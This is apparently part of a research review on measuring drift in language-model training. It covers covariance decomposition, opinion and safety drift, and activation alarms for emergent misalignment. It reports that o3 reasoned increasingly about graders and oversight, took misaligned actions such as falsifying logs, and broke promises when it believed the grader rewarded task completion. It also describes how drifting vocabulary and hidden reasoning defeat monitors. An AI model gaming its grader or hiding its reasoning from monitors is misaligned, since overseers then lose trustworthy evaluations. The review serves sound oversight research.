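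### Features inside the model

The third experiment measured traits in the model's activations. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the activations at one layer into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They scored each feature by its highest activation anywhere in the answer. Before training, they chose 15 of the 32,768 features: the five with the strongest positive correlation with correct answers, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost none.

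They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the same text always gave the same scores and the transmission term stayed at zero. Over 20 updates and three runs, they compared the predicted change in each correlated feature with a direct measurement from separate answers. The correlation between the two was 0.98, and a regression of prediction on measurement had a slope of 1.02, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

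Features that correlated with correct answers at the start of training generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers kept rising, from about 16 per cent in the first few batches to 63 per cent in the last few. A feature's initial correlation with the reward predicted the direction of its change fairly well, but not the size or duration. The results of a single audit of the reward at the start of training, like OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without "goblin", may therefore not hold for the whole run.

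When Soubki and colleagues let training change every layer, the transmission term became important for some features. On average it was 55 per cent as large as the measured change for the five features that had accompanied correct answers, but only 2 per cent as large for the five that had accompanied wrong ones. In one feature, number 27505, the two terms worked against each other over the first three updates:

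| Run | Selection | Transmission | Sum | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.100 | −0.151 | −0.051 | −0.049 |
| 2 | +0.108 | −0.161 | −0.053 | −0.062 |
| 3 | +0.096 | −0.154 | −0.058 | −0.063 |

A plot of this feature's level would show only a modest decline, because training favoured answers in which the feature was active while also making it less active in any given answer. Opposing changes can therefore hide each other even without a controller, and they are visible only in the separate terms.

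To save time in this version, Soubki and colleagues compared every third checkpoint instead of neighbouring ones. The ratios varied so much that 512 answers were equivalent to only 6 to 12 equally weighted ones, and in one run the average of $w$ was 0.26 instead of 1. They therefore repeated the measurement without ratios, by drawing new answers from both checkpoints and scoring the later checkpoint's answers with the activations of each. The opposing signs for feature 27505 remained in all three runs, but some other estimates changed. For one of the uncorrelated features in the third run, the selection term changed from +0.009 to −0.042.

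The overall agreement in this version also depends heavily on that first comparison, which contains the largest changes. Leaving it out lowers the correlation between prediction and measurement from 0.999 to 0.90.

These are the right experiments for checking that the estimator works, but their conditions are very different from those of slow drift in a commercial model. The largest model has 2 billion parameters, the longest language-model training run has 100 updates, and the clearest effects are large and fast. A trait that starts at 1 per cent and grows by 1 per cent of its current level per update would be almost undetectable in samples of 512 or 1,024 answers. The identity holds for models of any size, so the open question is how much computation a usable estimate would take for a large model with long answers.

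### Finding the reward behind the pressure

The ratio $w$ combines everything that went into an update, including all the rewards, the KL penalty and chance variation in which answers the model wrote. A positive covariance therefore shows that the update favoured the trait, but not which of these was responsible. This was not a problem for Soubki and colleagues, because each of their experiments had only one task reward, but a commercial model may be trained with many.

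To separate the causes, one could return to the same checkpoint, compute the update that each reward would have produced alone, and estimate a covariance for each. If the updates are small, these covariances should add up roughly to the total, but not exactly, because common optimisers rescale each update according to its size and to earlier updates.

Separating the causes is most important when somebody is already correcting the trait. Soubki and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that developers could subtract a penalty from the task reward:

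$$r_{\text{new}}(x,a)=r_{\text{task}}(x,a)-\lambda\,s(x,a)$$

Suppose developers correct for a trait by raising $\lambda$ whenever the trait becomes more common, and this keeps its level steady. The selection term for the whole update then stays near zero, because for a trait of the text this term equals the change in level. It is therefore no better than a plot of the output at detecting a pressure that the correction has balanced. Developers could detect that pressure from the growth in $\lambda$, or from a covariance computed for the task reward alone.

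Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures, also addresses the question of causes. Apollo Research published it on 3 December 2026 with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and reports having verified it empirically across different training pipelines and models. The framework is meant to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause instead of the symptom. The Price equation, by contrast, starts from the finished update and takes $w$ as given.

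Apollo Research also hopes that measurements will help settle arguments about training that are so far mostly qualitative, such as Redwood Research's behavioural selection model. According to this model, training favours a cognitive pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. The result also depends on how likely each pattern was at the start. The first part of the model closely resembles the selection term.

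Scores of a model's text cannot measure the aim behind it. One model might give correct answers because it aims to help the user, and another because it aims for a high reward. If both aims lead to the same answers on the test prompts, every text-based score is the same for both models, and so is every covariance computed from those scores. To tell the models apart, developers would need prompts on which the two aims lead to different answers, or a reliable measurement of the aim inside the model.

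### Choosing traits before and after the run

The method also requires someone to define the trait. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a related practice: the company tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across reinforcement learning steps and uses them to investigate how training contributes to that behaviour. The company's fixed tests, however, are often created only after someone has identified a failure, and nobody would have thought to list goblins as a trait to measure beforehand.

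The trait can be defined after the data are collected, because the ratio $w$ does not depend on it. Soubki and colleagues used a single sample of answers and ratios to evaluate all 15 features. If developers keep the answers and their ratios from every update, they can score them years later for any trait of the text, without keeping the checkpoints. Saving 512 answers of 256 tokens each means storing about 130,000 tokens per update, or roughly half a megabyte of text.

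The covariance computed from such an archive describes behaviour on its test prompts, which may differ from behaviour in use. OpenAI reports that some of its models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Measuring rare traits also requires a large archive. If one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, 40,000 answers will contain only about four that do.

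## Open training runs measured checkpoint by checkpoint

Outsiders cannot watch a company train a commercial model, but they can train small open models and test as many checkpoints as they like. Three groups have done this, measuring opinions, safety-related behaviour and internal activations. They chose the data and settings, so they also know what went into each run.

### Which stage of training moves a model's opinions

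In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on contested topics. They asked each checkpoint 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to every question. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and reported 92 per cent agreement with GPT-4o.

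If $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ on a topic at checkpoint $t$, the drift magnitude between two checkpoints is

$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s)$$

The drift time measures how early the change happens. It is the fraction of a training stage that passes before $v(s)$ comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value in that stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the model's opinions a lot, and quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When they used Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral stance rose by only 0.01, and the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

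The training data explains the difference. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples related to their test questions and classified the stances in them. In WildChat, 72.3 per cent were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had declined to take a side, while in Alpaca 67 per cent were supportive. Anyone who had run this search before training could have predicted the direction of both changes. Developers normally use these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so the change in opinions was a side effect, though it happened much faster than slow drift.

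The next stage trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using PPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) or SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage rarely changes the values set by SFT, but their figures are less clear-cut. On UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The SimPO rise of 27 percentage points is smaller than the largest effect of SFT, but it isn't negligible.

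The researchers suspected that the changes were small because of the data, since the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO raised opposition by 0.46 and PPO raised it by 0.08.

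Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and lowering the penalty weight did allow more movement. But they trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of the other two methods. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. In models that had already learned from Alpaca, however, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. (The published magnitudes are identical for the Llama and Qwen models in this setting, so one set is probably a misprint.) The results support checking the stances in any training data, but not a general ranking of the three algorithms.

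### Side effects of training on mathematics and code

Training can also accidentally change behaviours other than opinions. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured 15 dimensions of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy, stereotyping, willingness to accept correction, and instruction following. They took four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which the developers had already trained to behave well, and trained each one further on mathematics problems or programming tasks, using either SFT or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

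Each method has 60 results, one for each of the 15 dimensions in each of the four models, averaged over the two tasks. Elcock and colleagues used a statistical test to classify each result as equivalent to the starting model (within 5 percentage points of it), shifted, or inconclusive.

| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, ignoring its sign (percentage points) | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Equivalent to the starting model | 32 | 47 |
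| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Uncertain | 10 | 10 |

SFT changed safety and controllability (behaviour such as accepting correction and seeking power) the most, and factuality was also among the more affected areas. The largest single changes were a fall of 26 points and a rise of 18. All three RLVR shifts occurred in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but made up more facts.

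A margin of 5 points is wide for detecting slow drift. If each of five training rounds lowered the refusal rate by 4 points, every round could, with enough test questions, count as equivalent to the one before, even though the rate would fall by 20 points in total.

RLVR's advantage is also hard to attribute to the method itself. Elcock and colleagues trained it with a lower learning rate, fewer steps and a KL penalty (weight 0.005) that ordinary SFT lacked. The sum of the learning rate over all steps roughly indicates how far the optimiser could move the parameters, and this sum was nearly five times as large for SFT as for RLVR on mathematics and about twice as large on code. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one run, so the variation between random seeds is unknown.

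A separate experiment added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models. The average size of the change fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points at penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. This suggests that the penalty accounts for at least part of the difference between the methods. The penalty also reduced some beneficial changes because it applies to movement in any direction.

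The measured behaviours changed in different ways during training. One Qwen model's instruction-following score was down 7.39 points at the first checkpoint tested and 11.83 points at the end. Sycophancy sometimes shifted early and then partly returned to its starting level. Meanwhile, the model's activations kept moving away from those of the starting model, so a score that returns to its old value doesn't prove that the model has returned to its old state.

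### How an average hides opposite changes

Of the 60 SFT results, 28 moved in the desirable direction, 30 in the undesirable direction and two did not move. A developer who combined them into one score would see much less change than happened. In a made-up example of this problem with four scores, each change since the start of training has a standard error of 2 points, and positive numbers are improvements.

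| Score | Change halfway | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4 | −8 |
| Truthfulness | −2 | −4 |
| Following instructions | +4 | +8 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | +2 | +4 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 3 | 6 |
| Sum of squares, in standard errors | 10 | 40 |

The average stays at zero however much testing is added. Ignoring the sign helps, but the result is above zero even without drift, because chance alone would produce an average size of about 1.6 points here. The same applies to the 1.53 points for RLVR. Some of Elcock and colleagues' tests had only 250 questions, so chance could produce differences of several points.

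The last row gives the sum of the four changes after each is divided by its standard error and squared. If the errors are independent, this is the $T^2$ statistic from the reactor example, extended to four measurements. The limit for one false alarm in 370 is about 16.3, and the total would cross it roughly two thirds of the way through the run. As with the reactor, the developer would still need the separate plots to see what had changed.

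Cancellation can also happen inside a single dimension. When Bhatia and colleagues applied DPO to UltraFeedback, support for abortion rose by 0.07, opposition rose by 0.06 and neutrality fell by 0.13. On a scale from −1 for opposition to +1 for support, the average stance would have moved by only 0.01, although the model had become noticeably more willing to take sides. In Elcock and colleagues' SFT results, combining the individual sub-tests into dimensions reduced the average size of the change from 8.76 points to 4.96.

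### Reading drift from activations

Testing 15 dimensions at every checkpoint takes a lot of work, because the model has to write many answers and something has to grade them. Measuring the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, takes less. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used activations to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The paper studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

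Their method begins with the model before fine-tuning. For a trait such as honesty, they wrote five system prompts that ask for it and five that ask for its opposite. They combined each prompt with 30 questions and recorded the activations at one layer, just before the model would start its answer. This gives 150 lists of several thousand numbers for each side. If $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the two averages, the direction of the trait is

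$$d=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\rVert}$$

Dividing each difference by its length gives every direction a length of 1. The other six traits were helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

At every later checkpoint $k$, they ran 115 ordinary prompts through the model and averaged the activations to get $\bar h_k$. The movement along each direction since the start is

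$$\Delta_k=(\bar h_k-\bar h_0)\cdot d$$

Each checkpoint is reduced to seven numbers, which were also divided by the length of $\bar h_0$. The model doesn't have to generate any text, so repeating the measurement on the same checkpoint gives practically the same result. This avoids the sampling noise that makes a slow change in a rate hard to see. The uncertainty is in what can be inferred about behaviour from the seven numbers.

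Nghiem and colleagues carried out 48 calibration runs on four datasets, three with bad or mixed examples and one with harmless mathematics. They tested the behaviour of each checkpoint with 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The alarm sounds when the predicted share exceeds 6 per cent. They chose this threshold using only the calibration runs.

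A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its measured rate of misaligned answers is above the same 6 per cent, which takes at least five misaligned answers out of 72 gradable ones. If the true rate is 6 per cent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points from chance alone, so whether a borderline checkpoint counts as dangerous depends partly on luck.

Nghiem and colleagues tested the alarm on 36 runs with three other datasets. These runs had 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The alarm missed four of the dangerous ones (1.8 per cent) and sounded at five of the 251 safe ones (2.0 per cent). Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than 468 independent tests would provide. Allowing for this, the 95 per cent intervals are 0.4 to 3.6 per cent for misses and 0.4 to 4.4 per cent for false alarms. Alarms based on simpler measurements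 did worse:

| What the alarm used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along the one main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance the activations had moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of directions mattered as well as their number. Seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for style and tone, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 per cent.

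The method gave little advance warning. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm sounded at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. The method is therefore mainly useful for deciding when an expensive behavioural test is worth running.

### Harmless training also moves the activations

Any training changes the activations, so Nghiem and colleagues checked whether their alarm would respond to harmless fine-tuning. They took a dataset whose answers endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each of the same prompts. They trained each model separately on the two versions.

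In the Llama model, the harmless version moved the seven numbers 72 per cent as far as the dangerous one did, and in the Qwen model 65 per cent as far. Yet at the end of training, the share of misaligned answers was between 7.4 and 26.4 per cent for the dangerous versions, depending on the model, and below 0.5 per cent for every harmless one. A limit on distance alone would therefore have to be set very carefully to separate the two.

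Without refitting, the existing alarm falsely flagged two of 216 safe checkpoints and missed six of 96 dangerous ones. Four of the misses came from the Qwen model, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. All six missed checkpoints had measured rates between 6 and 8.4 per cent, close enough to the threshold that one or two answers could change their classification.

Distance is even less useful over longer runs. During 626 steps of training on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on movement along the main axis flagged about 69 per cent of the checkpoints, although none was dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the alarm two more inputs, the step count and the average movement per step. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in runs of the same length on risky financial advice, and its false-alarm rate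 was at most 2.8 per cent.

This fix may make slow drift harder to detect, because an alarm that accounts for the speed of movement could treat a slow change towards misalignment as ordinary training. The dangerous runs in this test set off the alarm within 20 to 100 steps, so they provide no evidence about misalignment that takes thousands of steps to develop.

### When the alarm needs recalibration

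The low error rates apply to the models and the training method used for calibration. Nghiem and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time and recorded how many dangerous checkpoints the alarm missed:

| Change in conditions | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Reworded prompts for finding the directions | 8.8% |
| Training all parameters instead of a small added set | 21.7% |
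| Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, without recalibration | 0% |
| A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, without recalibration | 100% |
| The same Qwen model, after recalibration | 16.4% |
| Starting from a model that was already misaligned | 100% |

The alarm worked on one larger model and failed completely on the other, so users can't assume it will transfer to a new model. The failure in the last row occurred because the seven numbers measure movement from a baseline at the start of the run, and a model that starts out misaligned can stay misaligned without moving. Recalibration only replaced missed checkpoints with false alarms. A control chart that uses an early checkpoint as its centre line has the same weakness.

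The alarm's miss rate also depends on the calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues left the bad medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the alarm missed every dangerous checkpoint in two models and 85 per cent of them in a third. Two of the three datasets in the main test also contained harmful professional advice, so the 1.8 per cent may depend partly on that resemblance. In a later test, however, the alarm missed only 7.6 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints from the advice runs when calibration excluded all the harmful advice but included the extreme sports data. Without the extreme sports data, it missed 68 per cent. The alarm therefore seems to need examples of the same model going wrong, though not necessarily in the same way.

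That is a serious limitation for slow drift in a commercial model, because developers rarely have labelled examples of a problem they haven't noticed. The covariance method needs a way to score the trait, but no labelled examples.

All of Nghiem and colleagues' runs used SFT, so nobody has shown that the seven directions work during reinforcement learning. Elcock and colleagues included RLVR and found strong correlations between behaviour and activations across their checkpoints, ranging in magnitude from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. However, the sign differed between traits. When training brought the activations for opposite examples of a trait closer together, the behaviour improved for some traits and got worse for others. A developer would have to learn the sign for each trait before using such a measurement as an alarm.

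Bhatia's and Elcock's teams studied models with at most 8 billion parameters, but some evidence for the importance of SFT comes from larger ones. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as a sign that their own finding extends to safety more broadly.

### How often to evaluate

In all three studies, much of the change came before or around the first measurement. Bhatia and colleagues saved the WildChat models every 500 steps, and a drift time of 0.09 in a run of about 6,000 steps falls near the first checkpoint. Over 60 per cent of the Qwen model's eventual drop in instruction-following score had occurred by the first test. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all parameters, movement along the main axis had levelled off by step 10, their first measurement after the start. It therefore makes sense to test more often at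 the start of a run and after any change in the data or rewards.

Spreading a fixed number of test answers over more checkpoints can make the estimate of total change less precise. Suppose a developer can collect 12,000 test answers during a run, and a trait that appears in about 10 per cent of answers is slowly becoming more common. Testing 6,000 answers at the start and 6,000 at the end measures the total rise with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points. Dividing them among 12 equally spaced checkpoints and fitting a straight line gives a standard error of 0.87 points. But two tests cannot show when the rise began, and they would miss a temporary problem in the middle. A CUSUM chart also needs the intermediate results to raise an alarm before the run ends.

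Companies already do some testing during training. For example, OpenAI flags misaligned behaviour. The usual final evaluation instead covers the version that users will receive, which works as long as the released model stays the same.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a single evaluation before release would no longer be enough if models kept learning from their users. Its example is a coding assistant that updates its parameters whenever people accept or reject its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gradually refuses less, even if nobody attacks the system, and after six months the original test of its refusals no longer describes how it behaves.

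This argument is hypothetical because, according to the post, continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models by January 2026. The experiments on open models make the premise plausible, since ordinary training on mathematics and code changed refusals and other safety behaviour. They also suggest that how quickly behaviour changed would depend heavily on the training method and any KL penalty.

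Evaluating such a system continuously could let the model learn from the tests and become good at passing them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore suggests several other measures, though it notes that none is fully developed. One is to limit how far a model may move from its evaluated state and automatically re-evaluate it when it goes further. The extreme sports experiment shows that a limit on distance alone would often trigger re-evaluation after harmless training, which may be acceptable if re-evaluation takes little time and compute. The distance would also have to be measured from the last version that passed a full evaluation, not from yesterday's model.

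Another suggestion is to keep a detailed log of what the model learned from its users. For the coding assistant, the log could show that most of the feedback on refusals rewarded the model for saying yes, even while the measured refusal rate was still within its normal range.

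## Changes in the reasoning text of models trained on checkable answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and RLVR usually scores only the answer. The reasoning can then change without lowering the reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example from a small model trained on school-level word problems. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The model wrote that this "is 2 - 25 = 23", which reverses the subtraction, but its answer of 23 is correct and earns the full reward.

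A reversed subtraction does no harm here, but developers also read reasoning text to learn how a model reached its answer or what it is about to do. In the reactor, a controller held the temperature steady while the cooling changed. Nothing controls the wording of the reasoning, so it can drift while accuracy rises as the developers hoped. The reward log contains only a one or a zero for each answer, so developers have to measure the text itself to detect the drift.

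### How far the language could drift

Sullivan and Koller treat a model $\pi$ as a probability distribution over pairs of a reasoning text and an answer, given a prompt $x$. They compare it with a distribution $P_H$ of what people would write, and define language drift as the average KL divergence over prompts:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(P_H(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

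Nobody can compute $P_H$, so the definition is useful for proofs but not for measurement. The first argument of this divergence is the distribution of human text, whereas the first argument of the usual training penalty is the trained model's distribution. The drift is therefore large if the model rarely writes what people would write, and infinite if the model gives any possible human text zero probability.

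In the proofs, an RLVR run is any series of checkpoints in which the average reward never falls. Consistent with this definition, a hypothetical model could always give the answer most likely to be correct, preceded by the reasoning text that people would be least likely to write. If we blend this model into the starting model in growing proportions, the reward never falls and the drift grows without limit. When the hypothetical model supplies 99 per cent of the output, the drift has grown by about $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

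SFT rules out such a series, because the model has to reproduce the reasoning text as well as the answer. Sullivan and Koller describe an SFT run as a series of checkpoints whose fit to the training text never gets worse, and prove that its drift has a finite upper limit. The limit can be enormous, because it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. If that ratio is 1.1 for each of 256 tokens, it is about 40 billion for the whole text, and the limit is at least roughly 40 billion nats. If an earlier model wrote some of the demonstrations, as in the goblin case, SFT will also teach that model's odd phrasing.

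The proofs assume a text-only model with a finite vocabulary and finite text lengths that gives every possible text a nonzero probability. These assumptions are reasonable. A more important limitation is that the proofs leave out the optimiser and any KL penalty, so they show what a reward permits, not what training will do. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, and accept that a particular SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

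### Whether limiting drift limits the reward

Sullivan and Koller also prove that for any limit on language drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward. They take this to suggest that developers of the most advanced models cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance.

The proof relies on the answers. To earn the highest possible reward, a model has to give the best answer with certainty, so every other answer has zero probability. People sometimes give those other answers, so the drift is infinite. Any model with finite drift can earn a little more by moving towards certainty.

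This can happen without any change in the language. Suppose a model writes exactly the solutions that people write, but chooses incorrect ones less often. If people are right with probability $p$ and the model with probability $q$, its drift is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For problems that people get right 90 per cent of the time, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time has a drift of 0.14 nats, and a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has a drift of 0.37 nats. The drift goes to infinity as the model's accuracy $q$ approaches 1, as the theorem requires, but very slowly, and a person might have written any of the solutions along the way.

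Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come from the answers alone, but argue that this still counts. If a model kept the human mix of reasoning texts on a task that people mostly get wrong, it could only answer correctly by attaching correct answers to incorrect reasoning, so the text would no longer mean what it used to. But a model can also answer correctly by writing the rare correct solutions more often. If people succeed 1 per cent of the time and the model 99 per cent, the formula gives 4.5 nats. That is almost the same drift as in the blend in which 99 per cent of the output had the least human reasoning possible, so the definition barely distinguishes a model that writes nonsense from one that rarely makes mistakes.

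The theorem is correct, but it does not show that high rewards require unreadable reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller have not tested it experimentally. Other work they cite gives better evidence of a conflict between reward and readability. DeepSeek found that its model R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalising the mixing made the text easier to read but reduced performance. A 2025 study by Jose found that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of advanced models made their results considerably worse. These findings suggest that making reasoning readable can reduce performance in particular models, but they do not show how large the reduction has to be.

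### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

If RLVR merely permits drift, something else must determine when it occurs. Sullivan and Koller suspect that a model drifts when it has to discover new behaviour, and stays close to its old language when it can already solve the problems. They tested this on GSM8K word problems with three pretrained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, with SFT on written solutions, using five random seeds for each.

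Before training, the models answered the question, then wrote another question and answered that too. The reward counted only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was often correct, so it could raise its reward a good deal just by learning to stop there. Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems.

To measure how readable the reasoning was, Sullivan and Koller cut each text off at ten points, from the beginning to 90 per cent of the way through. Three other small models read each fragment without the question and guessed the writer's answer. A guess counted as right if it matched that answer, even if the answer was incorrect. In a second version, the readers were models of the same type with the same kind of training but different seeds. The last two columns of the table give the area between the RLVR and SFT curves, which is negative where the RLVR texts were harder to follow.

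| Model | First answer correct before training | Last answer correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Correct after SFT | Outside readers | Sibling readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The outside readers found RLVR reasoning harder to follow in the two models for which the problems were new, and about equally easy in Qwen. The pattern was the same among checkpoints with similar accuracy. Sullivan and Koller also swapped in reasoning from other questions, which lowered the probability of the original answer in every model, so the answers did depend on the reasoning text.

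The pattern fits the paper's hypothesis, but the paper tests only one dataset, and only one model, Qwen, already knew how to solve much of it. Qwen may differ from the others for unrelated reasons. The paper also compares against SFT rather than the model before training. SFT taught the models to imitate tidy written solutions, so part of the gap may come from SFT making the reasoning clearer. A text that leaves the decisive calculation to its last line also scores low, however plain its language.

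Sibling Llama and Gemma models understood one another less well after RLVR training than after SFT training, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. Chance could produce this. If two phrasings are equally useful, one will happen to appear in more of the correct answers in a batch, and the update will make it a little more common. The reward does not reverse this change, and a run with another seed may favour the other phrasing.

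### Reasoning about the grader

Changes in what the text is about can matter more than odd grammar. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025, reports a rise in evaluation awareness, where a model's reasoning identifies the situation as a test. The paper covers part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in which reinforcement learning was meant to improve its capabilities and safety training had not yet begun. In alignment tests, the share of reasoning texts that identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. In capability tests, it stayed at zero.

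OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, covers any reasoning about how somebody might score or monitor the model from outside the scenario. Such reasoning became more common in both kinds of test. In one test, this happened while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer texts do not explain the rise.

According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, visible misbehaviour is generally becoming rarer in the most advanced models, but that did not happen in this run. In one test, the model answers a survey privately and then has to give a copy to a safety board that may deny it upgrades. The rate of misaligned actions in this test was high throughout and showed no significant net change. Reasoning about oversight and reward increased over the same period, so tracking actions alone would have missed the change in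 reasoning.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* explains that the researchers also had to revise what they thought they were measuring. They first assumed that the model was trying to work out whether a scenario was real, but it often identified a test correctly, reasoned at length and took the misaligned action anyway. In a simpler setting, the model came to follow hints about the reward over direct instructions as training went on. The term "evaluation awareness" therefore describes the trend poorly, though it was a reasonable name for what the researchers first noticed.

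The model's vocabulary also changed during the run. Early on, it rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of those uses referred to some form of oversight outside the scenario. OpenAI found these terms only through extensive manual review. A detector based on the vocabulary of early checkpoints would have missed a growing share of the reasoning about oversight.

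Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of the relevant texts at the start of a run and 40 per cent at the end, while their true share doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. Ignoring false alarms, the measured share is $0.8\times10 = 8$ per cent at the start and $0.4\times20 = 8$ per cent at the end, so the detector's decline hides the increase.

A fall in the measured share is just as ambiguous. In a test about falsifying logs, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the end of capabilities training and the release of o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In a test where a high score would prevent the model's deployment, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8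 per cent.

### Testing what the behaviour depends on

A model can act on information about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore tested this behaviour directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. If that belief changes, a reward-seeking model should behave differently.

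Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same o3 checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed a model acting on them. A capable model may disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt or treat the statement as a test, although stating them there would have been simpler.

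Both copies then attempted a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they could not finish the task without it. The table shows how often they broke the promise, with about 300 attempts per cell.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
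| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The two columns together show that the model's honesty had come to depend much more on the grader. A developer who tested only copies from the honesty column would see broken promises fall from 24 to 9 per cent and might conclude that the model had become more honest. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

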